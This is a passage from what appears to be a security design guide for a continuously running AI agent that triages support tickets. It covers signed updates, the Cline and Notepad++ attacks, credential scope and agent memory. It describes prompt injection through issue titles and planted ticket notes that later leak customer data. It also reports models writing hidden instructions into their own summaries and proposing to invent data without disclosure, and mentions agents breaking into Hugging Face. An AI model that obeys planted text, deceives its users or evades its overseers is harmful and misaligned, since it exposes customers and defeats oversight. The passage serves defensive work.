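3. The release process signs the file and its provenance, then discards the private key.
4. Sigstore adds the signature to a public log that allows only additions.
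5. The installer checks the signature, the name in the certificate and a proof that the entry is in the log.

The log combines its entries in pairs with a hash function, then repeats this with the results until a single value covers every entry. Proving that one entry belongs to a log of a million takes about 20 hashes, because each round halves the number of values. Anyone who has kept an earlier value can detect a later attempt to remove or change an entry.

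| Evidence | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Two of three signatures | Enough keyholders approved this file | Whether the file matches the source code |
| Build provenance | Which source code and build process produced the file | Whether the source code is harmless |
| Public log entry | The signature is on a record that everyone can see | Whether anyone checks the record |

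Two recent attacks on real update channels show where these checks would have made a difference.

### The unauthorised Cline release

Cline is a coding agent that developers run on their own computers. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), its maker's account, describes how the Cline team set up a different agent, Anthropic's Claude, in December 2025 to sort bug reports automatically on the code-hosting site GitHub. Any GitHub user could file a report, and Claude could run commands while reading it. A user could therefore run code on the machine that did the sorting by putting instructions in a report's title.

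That machine couldn't publish software or change Cline's source code. But it shared a cache of reusable files with the process that built Cline's nightly releases. An attacker could fill the cache until GitHub deleted the genuine files, then plant altered ones. The nightly process would load them and give the attacker access to the tokens for publishing releases.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline starts using the automatic sorting |
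| 1 January 2026 | Security researcher Adnan Khan reports the flaw privately |
| 9 February | Khan publishes it, and Cline removes the sorting within 30 minutes |
| 9 February | While replacing its tokens, Cline deletes the wrong one for npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages |
| 17 February, 3:26 am Pacific time | Someone uses the remaining token to publish Cline 2.3.0 |
| 17 February, 11:23 am | By this time, Cline has published a corrected version and cancelled the token |

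Cline CLI 2.3.0 was available for just under eight hours. The security company StepSecurity counted about 4,000 downloads, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026). The main program was identical to the previous version, and the only addition was a command that installed OpenClaw on the developer's machine. Cline's editor extensions were not affected, and Rizwan describes the added software as harmless.

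On 21 October, a malicious release of LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to language models, appeared on two public registries. It ran every time Python started and collected passwords, cloud credentials and the settings of AI coding tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part*.

Requiring build provenance would have stopped the unauthorized release of Cline 2.3.0. Whoever published it used a stolen token and bypassed Cline's release process, so they couldn't have produced a valid provenance statement. Cline has since stopped using long-lived npm tokens and now attaches a provenance statement to every version. These statements protect users only if their installer rejects versions without one.

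Provenance alone might not have stopped a more ambitious attacker, who could have used the poisoned cache to alter Cline inside its genuine release process. The resulting provenance statement would have been valid. SLSA's level 3 covers this case because it forbids one build from planting files in another's cache. The ticket host's owner should apply the same rule to `support-app`. The agent's pull requests start automated tests on the company's build system, and those tests must not share a cache or credentials with the process that publishes releases.

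Cline also believed it had cancelled the token, because npm's overview for the organisation showed no active tokens. Cline now tests whether the old credential still works.

### The hijacked Notepad++ updater

The attack on Notepad++, a free text editor for Windows, lasted months and reached few people. The attackers broke into the company that hosted the project's website, not into the program's source code. They redirected update requests from selected users to their own servers, according to a statement by maintainer Don Ho reproduced in CERT-Renater's *Notepad++ Hijacked by State-Sponsored Hackers* (2026). Several researchers suspect a Chinese state-sponsored group.

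The break-in began in June 2025. The attackers lost access to the server on 2 September, when routine maintenance updated its kernel and firmware, but they still had credentials for the host's internal services. The hosting company replaced those credentials by 2 December. Outside experts think the attack itself stopped on 10 November, while Ho says the whole compromise lasted from June to 2 December.

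Kaspersky's *The Notepad++ supply chain attack* (2026) reports attempts against about a dozen machines between July and October, based on data from the company's own security products. The machines belonged to individuals in Vietnam, El Salvador and Australia, a government body in the Philippines, a financial organisation in El Salvador and an IT provider in Vietnam. The genuine Notepad++ updater launched the false update, which collected details about the machine and then installed software for controlling it remotely. Palo Alto Networks later found targets in the United States and Europe too, so Kaspersky's count is a minimum.

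The Notepad++ updater used to accept an unsigned file containing the update's download address, and it didn't verify the installer's signature, according to Help Net Security's *Notepad++ secures update channel in wake of supply chain compromise* (2026). Version 8.8.9, released in December 2025, verifies the installer, and its developers say it aborts the update if verification fails. Version 8.9.2, released in February 2026, also verifies the file containing the download address.

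Verifying the installer's signature would have blocked the false updates, since the attackers controlled the web server but had no signing key. TUF's version numbers and expiry dates would also have stopped them from sending an old, validly signed version with a known flaw. If the updater had required an entry in a public signing log, such a selective attack would have been harder to hide, because the attackers would have had to list a file meant for a dozen victims where anyone could search for it.

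The ticket host's outbound rules would block a redirect to an unknown server, but the company's update server still has to download software from outside. If the update server accepted a false update, the ticket host would receive it over a permitted connection. The company therefore has to verify software before adding it to its repository, and the host has to verify it again.

The false updates did not change Notepad++ itself, so its version number stayed the same, as PeterJones points out in *FAQ* on the project's forum. A person might have noticed this, but nobody watches the ticket host's screen. The management server should therefore compare the installed version with the expected one after every update and raise an alert if they differ.

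### Skills, instructions and the remote model

TUF can protect the agent's text files as well as its programs, because it treats every file the same way. The company can publish the agent's instructions and skills through the same channel as its programs, with the same kinds of hashes and signatures.

The people who write an agent's instructions are often not the people who release its software. TUF lets the targets role delegate part of its trust, so the release engineers could allow two people in customer support to sign only the files in the `instructions` folder. A thief with both their keys could change the agent's instructions but not its program.

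Before a skill from a public registry is used on the ticket host, an engineer copies it into the company's repository, reads the text and any scripts, and publishes that exact copy. Later changes in the registry then don't affect the host. The agent must also be unable to fetch skills itself, because otherwise an attacker could suggest one in a ticket.

The company can treat tool servers similarly if it runs them itself. If another organisation runs a server, the host can only compare its tool descriptions with an approved copy and refuse to use the server when they change. This check won't detect changes to the server's code, which the host can't see, if the descriptions stay the same.

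The remote model is the hardest to control. Some providers offer fixed, dated versions, and the company should choose one so that the model doesn't change without warning. The company must still trust the provider to serve that version, and the provider will eventually retire it. Before switching, the company could replay 50 stored tickets with the new version, including 10 that contain hostile instructions, and compare the proposed tool calls with the old version's. This test finds large changes but can easily miss rare failures. A model that follows the instructions in one hostile ticket in five would pass all ten about 11% of the time, since 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11.

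### Who may publish and who may install

An intruder on the ticket host would gain far more from publishing updates than from receiving them, because a published update could spread to other machines. The host should therefore never have permission to publish updates.

| Party | What it may do | What it may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Updater on the ticket host | Fetch, verify and install files | Publish or sign anything |
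| Agent program | Read its own program, skills and instructions | Change those files, or start, delay or configure an update |
| Update server | Serve files and sign timestamps | Sign targets or root files |
| Release engineers | Sign approved files | Install them on the host directly |

The updater runs as a system service with its own identity, perhaps `spiffe://company.example/updater`, which has read-only access to the update server. It needs administrator rights because it replaces system files. The agent runs under the ordinary account `ticketagent` and cannot send the updater commands. If the model acts on a ticket that describes an urgent fix at some web address, the agent can at most mention the fix in a pull request.

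Many agents can edit their own instructions or install missing libraries. This is convenient on a personal machine, but on the ticket host it would let a hostile ticket cause a permanent change. The instruction and library files should belong to another account, so that the operating system blocks such changes even if the model attempts them.

If the company stored the agent's instructions in `support-app`, the agent could still change them through an ordinary pull request, because a busy reviewer might miss the edit among many code changes. The instructions and the update settings should be in a separate repository where the agent can't open pull requests.

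### Staged rollout

Signatures prove that an update comes from the right people, but those people can still publish a faulty one. In July 2024, a defective update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers worldwide and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. Microsoft had certified CrowdStrike's core program, but Federal News Network's *Effective EDR* (2024) explains that the content updates, which tell the program what to look for, came out too often to be certified individually. Like those content updates, an agent's instructions and skills change often and look less risky than new code, so companies may test them less.

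A staged rollout limits the damage from a faulty update. The company installs the update on a few machines and watches them before continuing. Suppose it has 100 agent hosts and a fault affects one machine in ten. If the first stage covers 5 hosts, the chance of seeing the fault is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If the second stage adds 25 hosts, the chance rises to 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%, before the other 70 get the update.

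With only one ticket host, the company can't stage a rollout that way. It can instead keep a test copy of the host, ideally on the same server model, with invented customer records and a repository nobody uses. The copy installs each update a day early, restarts and works through stored tickets. This test reveals faults that occur every time, but a single machine would probably miss a fault that affects one machine in ten.

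### Automatic rollback

If an update stops the ticket host from starting, nobody is there to repair it. The owner can solve this with two copies of the operating system on the disk:

1. The updater writes the new system to the inactive copy.
2. At 03:00, the bootloader starts the new copy on trial.
3. The host checks that it can open its tunnel, reach the management server and get a credential for the agent.
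4. If all three work within 10 minutes, it marks the new copy as good.
5. If not, the host restarts from the old copy and reports the failure.

A small hardware timer should trigger the restart, because a crashed system can't restart itself.

Automatic rollback only partly conflicts with TUF's ban on old versions, because the host returns to a copy it already has and accepts no old file from outside. But an attacker who could make the new system fail its checks, for example by blocking the network at 03:00, could force the host back to a version with a known flaw. The old copy should therefore be available for only a few days, and never after an urgent security fix has passed its trial.

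If the company discovers a fault weeks later, it can publish the old program again under a new, higher metadata version. The host accepts it because the release engineers have signed a current statement that this is the right program. An attacker with only the old signed files can't produce that statement.

### Approving the patch before the restart

Even a correct, well-tested patch can lock the host out, because it can make up to three records of the expected software out of date. The first row below applies only if the owner ties the disk key to signed measurements as well as requiring the Tang servers.

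| Record the company forgot to update | What happens after the 03:00 restart | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Signed measurements for unlocking the disk | The disk stays locked | Automatic rollback, or a visit with the recovery passphrase |
| The checking server's list of good measurements | The next certificate renewal fails, and the host loses the network when its certificate expires | An administrator adds the new values, with at least 16 hours to do it |
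| The program hash in SPIRE | The agent gets no credential and tickets wait | An administrator registers the new hash |

The remedy is to approve first and install afterwards:

1. The test copy installs the patch, restarts and records its new measurements.
2. The release engineers sign the measurements for the disk and the patch itself.
3. The checking server adds the new values and keeps the old ones.
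4. An administrator registers the new program hash in SPIRE beside the old one.
5. The updater on the ticket host sees the patch only after these steps are complete.
6. After a week without problems, the company removes the old values.

Removing the old values in the last step keeps an old, flawed kernel from passing attestation, but if the company removes them too early, a host that rolls back will also fail attestation. Firmware updates need particular care because different server models produce different measurements, and the test copy may not predict the right ones.

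If an attacker had altered the test copy, its measurements would reflect the altered software, and the company would approve that software for the real host. For the kernel and bootloader, the company can check for this by computing the expected values from the signed files and comparing them with what the test copy recorded.

### How quickly to install patches

Testing takes time, and attackers use that time. In 2024, Federal News Network called the delay a small price for a safer rollout. The price has risen since then, because AI now finds flaws much faster. Microsoft's monthly fixes show the change:

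| Month in 2026 | Flaws Microsoft fixed |
|---|---|
| June | Nearly 200 |
| July | More than 570 |
| August | At least 398 |
| September | 999 |
| October | 1,413 |
| November | 1,093 |

Cybernews' *Microsoft fixes 1,400+ vulnerabilities in October, exceeding 2025’s annual total* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more vulnerabilities in October than the 1,273 it fixed in all of 2025. Microsoft credits AI with finding so many. The ticket host runs Linux, so it needs none of these fixes, but Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Plugs Nearly 400 Security Holes* (2026) reports that Cisco, Google, Mozilla and Oracle are also releasing more fixes, and more often.

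Attackers exploit very few of the flaws. According to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), vendors had recorded about 95,000 this year by November, and only 217 of them, about one in 440, were added to the US government's list of exploited flaws. By October, only 26 Microsoft flaws had been added this year. In Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026), Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra recommends fixing those first. This is sensible, but a flaw is added to the list only after someone has exploited it, so the earliest victims get no warning.

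Fixes also cause failures. Microsoft had to release an emergency patch to repair what its September updates broke, according to Tom's Guide's *Microsoft just patched a record 1,400+ flaws* (2026). AI-written fixes may add to this problem. Researchers at 1Password found that more than half the time, language models' patches for complex new flaws failed, added another weakness or did both, Krebs on Security reported in August. The ticket host's agent writes fixes for `support-app`, so this finding is another reason to keep human review and tests for its pull requests.

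#### The case for speed

Recent attacks on PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, show why it is important to patch quickly. Researchers found two critical flaws in August with the help of an OpenAI model. They planned to announce them together with a fix in October, but details leaked and the PHP project rushed the fix out on 21 October. Amazon had already recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, according to *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites* (Richter, 2026). Richter also reports that Cloudflare, a company that filters web traffic, saw thousands of attempts in the 10 hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and millions by that night.

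A company that waited a week would have been exposed to all of those attempts. The Wikimedia Foundation took its cloud services offline on 20 October, without waiting for the fix, because volunteers manage the software there and it couldn't guarantee that every machine was up to date, according to its *Impact of PHP vulnerabilities on Wikimedia Cloud Services* (2026).

However, the attacks did less damage than the number of attempts suggests. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026) reports only a handful of confirmed break-ins after three weeks, mainly through Palo Alto Networks firewalls whose administration pages were open to the internet. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) explains that attackers had to know a server's exact PHP version and build to take control of it. More break-ins may come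 to light. Infosecurity Magazine warns that one form of the attack could read passwords and keys from a server's memory without leaving a program behind, so installing the fix doesn't undo an earlier theft.

#### The case for caution

However, a day on a test machine would not reveal a defect that takes months to cause trouble. Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US aviation authority all had serious failures within a week in November. The government and the companies found no link between the failures and no sign of a cyberattack. The Los Angeles Times article *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026) reports that Microsoft partly blamed a "latent defect" in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer.

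The NSA's outage has the clearest connection to urgent patching. Cyprus Mail's *NSA hit by outage as US tech disruptions mount* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, attributed it to fixes for the PHP flaws and said some systems were not restarting as expected. The NSA mentioned only routine maintenance. Information Age's *NSA outage raises questions over global IT failures* reports that Clayton later described the cause to Congress as "routine upgrades". His first explanation is plausible but rests on his word, and the other November outages don't show that rapid security patching was to blame.

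The malicious LiteLLM release appeared on the same day as the PHP fix. A company that reacted to the PHP news by updating everything at once could have installed both. How long to wait before installing an update therefore depends on the kind of update and how exposed the machine is.

#### A schedule for the ticket host

| Update | When the ticket host installs it |
|---|---|
| Operating system fix for a flaw that attackers already exploit | The same night, after a few hours on the test copy |
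| Other operating system fixes | Once a week, after three days on the test copy |
| New versions of the agent program, libraries and skills | Seven days after release, unless they fix an exploited flaw |
| Instructions | Any night, after a second person has reviewed them and the test copy has replayed stored tickets |
| Remote model | When the replay test passes, and well before the provider retires the old version |
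| Firmware | Every three months, on a night when someone can reach the office the next morning |

The seven-day wait for libraries would have avoided the Cline release, which lasted eight hours. It would not have helped against the Notepad++ attack, which went on for months, so the wait can't replace signature checks.

Updates to the ticket host can wait for a few hours of testing because, unlike the PHP servers, it accepts no incoming connections. But it still receives tickets from strangers, so a flaw in the software that processes ticket text should count as exposed.

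The company's VPN gateway is at greater risk because it has to accept connections from outside. In November, Chris Goettl of the software company Ivanti told Krebs on Security that about 44% of this year's exploited flaws were in a group that includes such edge devices. The gateway should get fixes first, then the broker, which holds the credentials for three outside services.

If a serious flaw becomes public before a fix is ready, the company can pause the agent and leave only the updater and management connection running. For a ticket host that is active two hours a day, pausing overnight does little more than leave a queue of unread tickets in the morning.

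## What changes when an agent runs continuously rather than on demand?

Signed updates protect the programs on the ticket host, but not the agent's notes and temporary files, which stay on disk from one run to the next. An intruder's files can stay there too. An on-demand agent avoids this because it runs each task in a fresh environment, which the operator resets or destroys afterwards. A continuous agent, such as the one on the ticket host, keeps its state and wakes itself by timer or event over weeks or months.

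### A clean machine for every task

Windows 365 for Agents, a Microsoft service, follows the on-demand pattern. It runs agents on Cloud PCs, which are virtual Windows desktops in Microsoft's data centres, and many agents share one pool of them. As Microsoft describes it, a task goes roughly like this:

1. An administrator decides in advance which agents may use the pool.
2. The agent requests a machine, and the service checks out a free one to it, much as a library lends a book.
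3. Microsoft's directory service, Entra, evaluates the agent's identity and the circumstances of the request before it permits the connection.
4. The agent works under its own user account, which no employee shares.
5. The agent checks the machine back in, and the service resets it.

The agent's identity is tied to the session rather than the machine. An agent could use machine 12 in the morning and machine 31 in the afternoon under the same account. Microsoft explains that the service cryptographically binds each session token to the machine in use, so the morning's token works only on machine 12, and a thief who copied it to another computer couldn't use it. No credentials survive the reset.

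Pooling makes the machine's identity less informative. The ticket host's certificate identifies one server that the company expects to see every day. A pooled machine's identity shows only that it belongs to the pool, so a database has to allow or refuse access based on the agent's account. Administrators therefore manage the machines through pool-wide policies instead of one by one, according to Microsoft.

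A reset cleans the machine but doesn't undo what the agent did elsewhere. If a ticket containing malicious instructions led a pooled agent to paste customer records into a pull request, the pull request would still be there after the reset. The reset would also destroy any evidence on the machine, so investigators would have to rely on logs kept in other services.

Microsoft also recommends running agents unattended for repetitive, low-risk work and involving a person when an operation is sensitive or the task requires decisions. The ticket host fits neither description well because it does the same job 20 times a day, but choosing a fix requires judgement. Microsoft's hybrid pattern suits it better. In that pattern, the agent gathers information and prepares a result, a person reviews it, and the agent finishes the work. On the ticket host, the review happens at the pull request.

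That review may not happen until morning. An on-demand agent could keep its machine all night, or release it and lose its place in the task. To continue the next day on a clean machine, it needs to save some information elsewhere.

### What can persist on a continuous host

OpenClaw can recall interactions from weeks or months earlier, according to Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis*. This memory is useful to its owner, but a planted instruction can last just as long. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) argues that such agents are insecure by default because they combine untrusted input, autonomous action, add-ons and privileged access in a single loop. With memory, the output of one pass through that loop can become the input of a much later one.

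Suppose a hostile ticket arrives on Monday that looks like a bug report but says all fixes for this customer must include the full account record "for testing". The agent saves this instruction as a useful fact about the customer. The agent's tokens expire, and the host restarts at 03:00 with every boot measurement correct. On Thursday, after about 60 more runs, the customer files a genuine ticket. The agent loads the saved note and puts the account record in a pull request. An engineer who investigates Thursday's ticket will find nothing wrong with it, because the instruction came from Monday's ticket.

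Harmful notes can come from the model itself as well as from an attacker. A model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, so on a long task it may write a summary and continue from it in a fresh context. In September, OpenAI disclosed that models in training had sometimes put unauthorised instructions into these summaries, according to *OpenAI’s models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026).

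OpenAI found 27 summaries with jailbreak-like instructions in one training run of an unreleased model. One summary carried a fake "BREACH ALERT" into the next context, telling the model to ignore the developer's messages, but the model recognised it as suspicious. Another, from a literature review, added that the final answer must be under 30 words, use no tools and cite nothing. In the next context, the model obeyed and returned a 23-word refusal. The more dangerous instruction looked like an ordinary requirement, so a filter that searches summaries for obvious attacks could easily miss it.

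According to a separate disclosure, some summaries that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote during training encouraged later contexts to hide mistakes. When one agent couldn't find historical data for a financial model, its summary proposed inventing reasonable values and disclosing this only if the user asked. OpenAI flagged this kind of behaviour in 2.15% of summaries from that model's training and 0.27% for the later GPT-6 Astra. These rates come from reinforcement learning, in which hiding a failure can earn a reward, so they don't predict how often deployed agents do it. But the findings show that a fresh context gives little protection if it starts by reading a bad summary.

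### An "always-on" agent is mostly asleep

Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) explains that "always-on" describes only the user's experience. The agent sleeps most of the time and wakes for short runs. In each run, an event arrives, the agent does its work, and it saves what the next run will need.

Anthropic builds such agents from five components: an event inbox, timers, memory, permissions and an outbox. Every source writes its events to the inbox, which is a persistent list. A separate worker program takes events from the list and starts the runs. If each source called the agent directly, two events could start competing runs, and a crash could lose an event. On the ticket host, competing runs might open two pull requests for the same bug.

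Cloudflare's *Long-running agents* describes these agents as "durable identities, not always-on processes." Cloudflare's platform puts an agent to sleep after about two idle minutes. The agent keeps its stored data and schedule but loses anything held only in memory and any open requests to other services. If 10,000 agents are each active 1% of the time, only about 100 run at any moment. Cloudflare uses this figure to argue that its platform costs less than rented servers, but it also matters for security, because an agent can exist for months even though none of its processes lasts more than a few minutes.

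The machine and the agent therefore need different kinds of access. The ticket host needs a standing identity because it has to unlock its disk, renew its certificate, fetch patches and report faults whether or not the agent is working. It doesn't need access to customer records or the code repository between runs, so the company can grant that access each time the agent starts.

### Permissions for a single run

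On the ticket host, each wake could work like this:

1. A timer starts the agent program, which gets its certificate from SPIRE.
2. The program asks the company's authorisation server for permission to begin a run.
3. The server checks the certificate, confirms that a run is due and checks that nobody has paused the agent.
4. The server creates a run number and issues 10-minute tokens that contain it.
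5. The database service uses the run number to count lookups and to check that each ticket belongs to this run.
6. When the agent finishes, the server closes the run, and services that check its status refuse any tokens that are left.

Step 3 matters because an intruder on the host could start the agent program at any time. If the authorisation server accepts only one run in each 72-minute slot, the intruder can't generate extra sets of tokens. The schedule must be on the server because an intruder could edit a schedule on the host.

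An agent triggered by events has no fixed slots, but each event can limit the agent's permissions. If ticket 4127 triggers the run, the token can cover only that ticket. This is narrower than the access on the ticket host, where one run may handle several tickets. But anyone who can file a ticket can start a run, so the owner still needs a daily limit on runs.

Cloudflare lets developers save checkpoints so that an agent that crashes in the middle of a run can restart where it stopped. The checkpoint should record which steps the agent completed, such as opening a pull request, but not the credentials it used. The restarted agent should request new credentials, because an administrator may have paused it in the meantime.

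Some services cannot issue a credential for a single run. OpenAI has let customers set an expiry date for project API keys since 10 September, and administrators can now cap the lifetime of new keys, according to OpenAI's *Laidiena piezīmes* (2026), the Latvian version of its release notes. A key that expires after 30 days is better than one that never expires, but it still works when no run is open. The credential broker should therefore hold the key and forward requests only during a run.

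### How many hours the credentials are exposed

A rough calculation for the ticket host shows how much time per-run permissions save. If the agent's task credentials work only during its 20 six-minute runs, a thief can use them for 2 hours a day. Standing credentials work for all 24, which is 12 times as long. The crude set-up had four such secrets, one for each destination, and therefore exposed 4 × 24 = 96 credential-hours a day. The result depends heavily on how closely a credential's lifetime matches the run:

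| How long each credential works | Hours a day, per credential | Credential-hours a day for four |
|---|---|---|
| Until someone replaces it | 24 | 96 |
| One hour from the start of each run | 20 | 80 |
| 10 minutes from the start of each run | 3.3 | 13.3 |
| Until the 6-minute run ends | 2 | 8 |

In the second row, a new one-hour credential every 72 minutes means that a valid one exists for most of the day, even though each is short-lived. The same is true of the agent's one-hour SPIFFE certificate, unless the gateway accepts it only during scheduled runs.

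The calculation leaves out theft during a run. Two hours out of 24 is a fair measure of the risk only if thieves arrive at random moments and leave at once. A hostile ticket affects the agent only when the agent reads it, which is always during a run, when the credentials work. An intruder who stays on the host waits at most 66 minutes for the next run. Per-run permissions do little against either threat, so limits on what the agent can do during a run are still necessary.

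In another respect, the calculation understates the benefit, because it leaves out how long a stolen copy remains useful. If a thief copies a long-lived database password and the company replaces it 30 days later, the thief has had 720 hours of access, compared with at most 10 minutes for a stolen 10-minute token.

### Which controls depend on a reset

Some of the ticket host's controls work the same way whether its agent runs continuously or on demand. Others need new credentials or counters each time the agent wakes, or weaken because nothing clears the machine between runs.

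| Control | Effect of running continuously | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Machine key in the TPM | None | The key can't leave the chip, however long the host runs |
| Outbound rules | None | The gateway and router apply them to every connection |
| Signed updates | None | The host checks each update before installing it |
| Access tokens and vault secrets | The company should issue them for each run | The agent doesn't need them while it sleeps |
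| Limit on database lookups | The count should start again with each run | A fixed total would eventually stop the agent |
| Boot measurements | Weaker | They can be up to 24 hours old and don't cover the agent's notes |
| Sandbox for commands | Weaker | Files left by one command can affect the next |
| Review of the agent's instructions | Weaker | The agent's notes add text that nobody has reviewed |

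A per-run limit also lets damage accumulate over time. If a planted note makes the agent leak one customer's record per run, each run stays far below the cap of 15 lookups, but the agent leaks 20 records a day and 140 a week. A monitor that judges each run separately would not flag this. The company should compare runs over several weeks, for example by counting how many pull requests contain text that matches customer records.

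### Rebuilding the host and moving its memory

A continuous agent can regain some of the protection of a reset. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026) states the principle in a heading, "Don't adopt a pet", which refers to an old joke among administrators about servers that people maintain by hand when they should replace them.

#### Scheduled rebuilds

The ticket host already restarts every night, so it could start each time from a fresh copy of its operating system and agent program. Its machine key in the TPM survives the rebuild, so the host doesn't have to enrol again. If intrusions are equally likely at any hour, an intruder has 12 hours on average before a nightly rebuild, compared with three and a half days before a weekly one.

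The host's nightly rebuild has to begin outside the running system, because an intruder with administrator rights could interfere with an updater that runs inside it. Protected startup code could check the new copy's signature before starting it. Even with that check, the rebuild doesn't remove the flaw that let the intruder in or any changes to the firmware. The host should send its logs to another machine before each rebuild, or the rebuild will erase the evidence.

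The owner can reset the agent's working environment much more often than the whole host. A new container for each run would discard temporary files and altered libraries every 72 minutes. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, has a cloud feature called routines that works this way. According to AI Central's *The Agentic Runtime*, Anthropic creates a container for each run when a schedule or outside event triggers a routine. An agent can therefore run on a schedule for months without a permanent machine.

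#### Separate storage for memory

An agent that runs continuously has to keep its memory outside its container. AI Central reports that Anthropic's Managed Agents, a service for long-running agents, originally kept everything in one container, so a container failure destroyed the whole session. Anthropic then split the service into an append-only log, the program that calls the model, and a replaceable container for running code. Similarly, OpenAI's Agents SDK restores an agent's saved state in a new container and keeps credentials away from the code the model writes, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI updates Agents SDK, adds sandbox for safer code execution* (2026).

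Both designs protect mainly against lost work, and a new container will restore a planted instruction as faithfully as a useful note. Popular AI therefore recommends checking what the agent writes to memory, recording where it came from and keeping the agent's rules somewhere else. For the ticket host, the company could do the following:

- Store routine facts in fixed fields, such as ticket number, status and pull request, which leave no room for an instruction.
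- Attach each free-text note to one customer and load it only for that customer's tickets.
- Record which ticket led to each note, and which notes the agent loaded in each run.
- Delete free-text notes after 30 days unless an engineer keeps them.

Recording which notes each run loaded makes it possible to clean up after a planted note. If an engineer discovers on Friday that a note was planted through a ticket on Monday, they need to delete it and find any further notes the agent wrote under its influence. The agent may have loaded the planted note in up to 80 runs by then.

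Companies can run OpenAI's workspace agents, a related product, on a schedule. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) describes separate memory for each user in ChatGPT and for each channel in Slack. This limits how far a bad note spreads, although it still affects everyone in the same Slack channel. Administrators can also export logs that show when an agent reads, writes or deletes a memory.

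#### A new identity for each run

The company could also give the agent a different name for each run, such as `ticket-agent/run-0713`. Logs would then show which run did what, and an administrator could block one run without affecting the others. But the database would have to accept new names, probably through a rule that matches everything beginning with `ticket-agent/`. If the company wrote that rule too broadly, other programs could use it. Gradual changes in the agent's behaviour would also be harder to notice if the logs listed the agent under 600 names a month.

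Microsoft's approach avoids both problems by keeping the agent's account and changing only the session. The ticket host can do the same by always identifying the agent as `ticket-agent` and including the run number in each token.

### How OpenAI runs persistent agents internally

OpenAI runs persistent agents like OpenClaw within the company. In *Securing persistent agents like OpenClaw at OpenAI*, OpenAI attributes their security to a combination of trusted control services, sandboxing from its coding agent Codex, automatic review, agent identity and observability, which means recording enough to see what the agents are doing. A reset is not on that list. The ticket host has a counterpart to most of these protections:

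| Part of OpenAI's design | What such a part contributes | Counterpart for the ticket host |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted control services | Decisions that the agent can't alter | Authorisation server, broker and management server |
| Codex sandboxing | Limits on what commands can touch | Separate user account and a test machine with no network |
| Automatic review | A check on actions when no person is available | Only fixed rules |
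| Agent identity | Permissions and logs specific to the agent | SPIFFE identifier |
| Observability | A record for detecting and investigating problems | Logs under the agent's identifier |

Control services, which hold an agent's schedule, permissions and logs, matter most when the agent runs continuously. If they are all on the agent's own machine, an intruder there can change them and stay indefinitely. Keeping them elsewhere lets the company decide what the agent may do next even after losing control of that machine.

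OpenAI's developer documentation describes two layers of security controls in Codex. The first is a sandbox, which the operating system enforces when Codex runs on a local machine. It typically confines the agent to its current working folder, and network access is off by default. The second is an approval policy, which determines when the agent must stop and ask a person, for example before it uses the network. The sandbox works whether or not anyone is present, but the approval policy depends on someone being available to answer.

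Automatic review can fill that gap, but its value depends on what the reviewer sees. A second model that reads the hostile ticket could fall for the same trick as the agent. If it sees only the proposed action and the company's rules, the ticket's text can't influence it directly, but it may not know enough to recognise a bad request. On the ticket host, a reviewer could compare each pull request with the bug description and hold back any that contain unrelated data. The network rules wouldn't stop these, since they permit every pull request to `support-app`.

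People still review what agents have done after the event. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, an AI system examines security alerts from the company's own use of Codex. The security team uses its analysis to distinguish expected behaviour and harmless mistakes from activity that needs a response. Since its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI has also begun monitoring all internal deployments that use tools, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It tests how reliably its monitors can detect problems in a model's reasoning and actions, because a model is harder to supervise when its intentions are hidden.

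Logs usually arrive too late to stop a short run. For OpenAI's workspace agents, 99% of events appear in the exported logs within 30 minutes. With the same delay, the ticket host's 6-minute run would often be over before anyone could read about it, though there would still be time to use the logs to block the next run. Automatic review therefore has to stop a harmful action during the current run.

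Workspace agents also show why standing access is hard to avoid. By default, they need a person's approval before they change anything. But in Slack, they generally use shared or agent-owned connections, because Slack can't pause a run while each user logs in. Without a person to authenticate, the permission has to exist already or come from a service such as the ticket host's authorisation server.

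### How dots keep their workspaces and sign-ins

OpenAI's dots are continuously running agents for the public, and they have to use ordinary websites. Each dot's cloud computer has a protected workspace. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) says that owners can set custom rules and that a separate check takes place before a dot acts. Separate computers make it harder for one dot to interfere with another, but they don't isolate the tasks that a single dot does on different days.

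The difference from a pooled machine is clearest in sign-ins. Dots can log in through the password manager 1Password, which prompts the owner to approve each request and then fills in the password itself. According to Engadget's *1Password will let you hand your data security over*, the model never receives the password, and the access covers specific items for one session.

After a successful login, a website normally gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that keeps it signed in. Notebookcheck warns that in ChatGPT Work, a related OpenAI product, this cookie stays in the cloud browser for later tasks. Anyone who has the cookie can enter the account without the password or the second factor. Dots can stay signed in to websites too, so access carefully approved on Monday may still be available to a dot that is misled on Friday. 1Password can withhold the password the next time,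 but that doesn't help if the website doesn't require another login.

| | Windows 365 for Agents | Dots | Ticket host with per-run permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Any free one in the pool | One for each dot | One server |
| Sign-ins | New for each session | Can last until the website ends them | New tokens for each run |
| What can affect the next task | Changes in outside systems | Those changes, plus saved logins and anything harmful in the workspace | Those changes, plus the agent's notes and files |

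The owner of a dot can reduce the risk by signing it out of important accounts after each task. This is less convenient because the dot will have to ask for access again next time, perhaps while the owner is asleep.

### Whether to reset or persist

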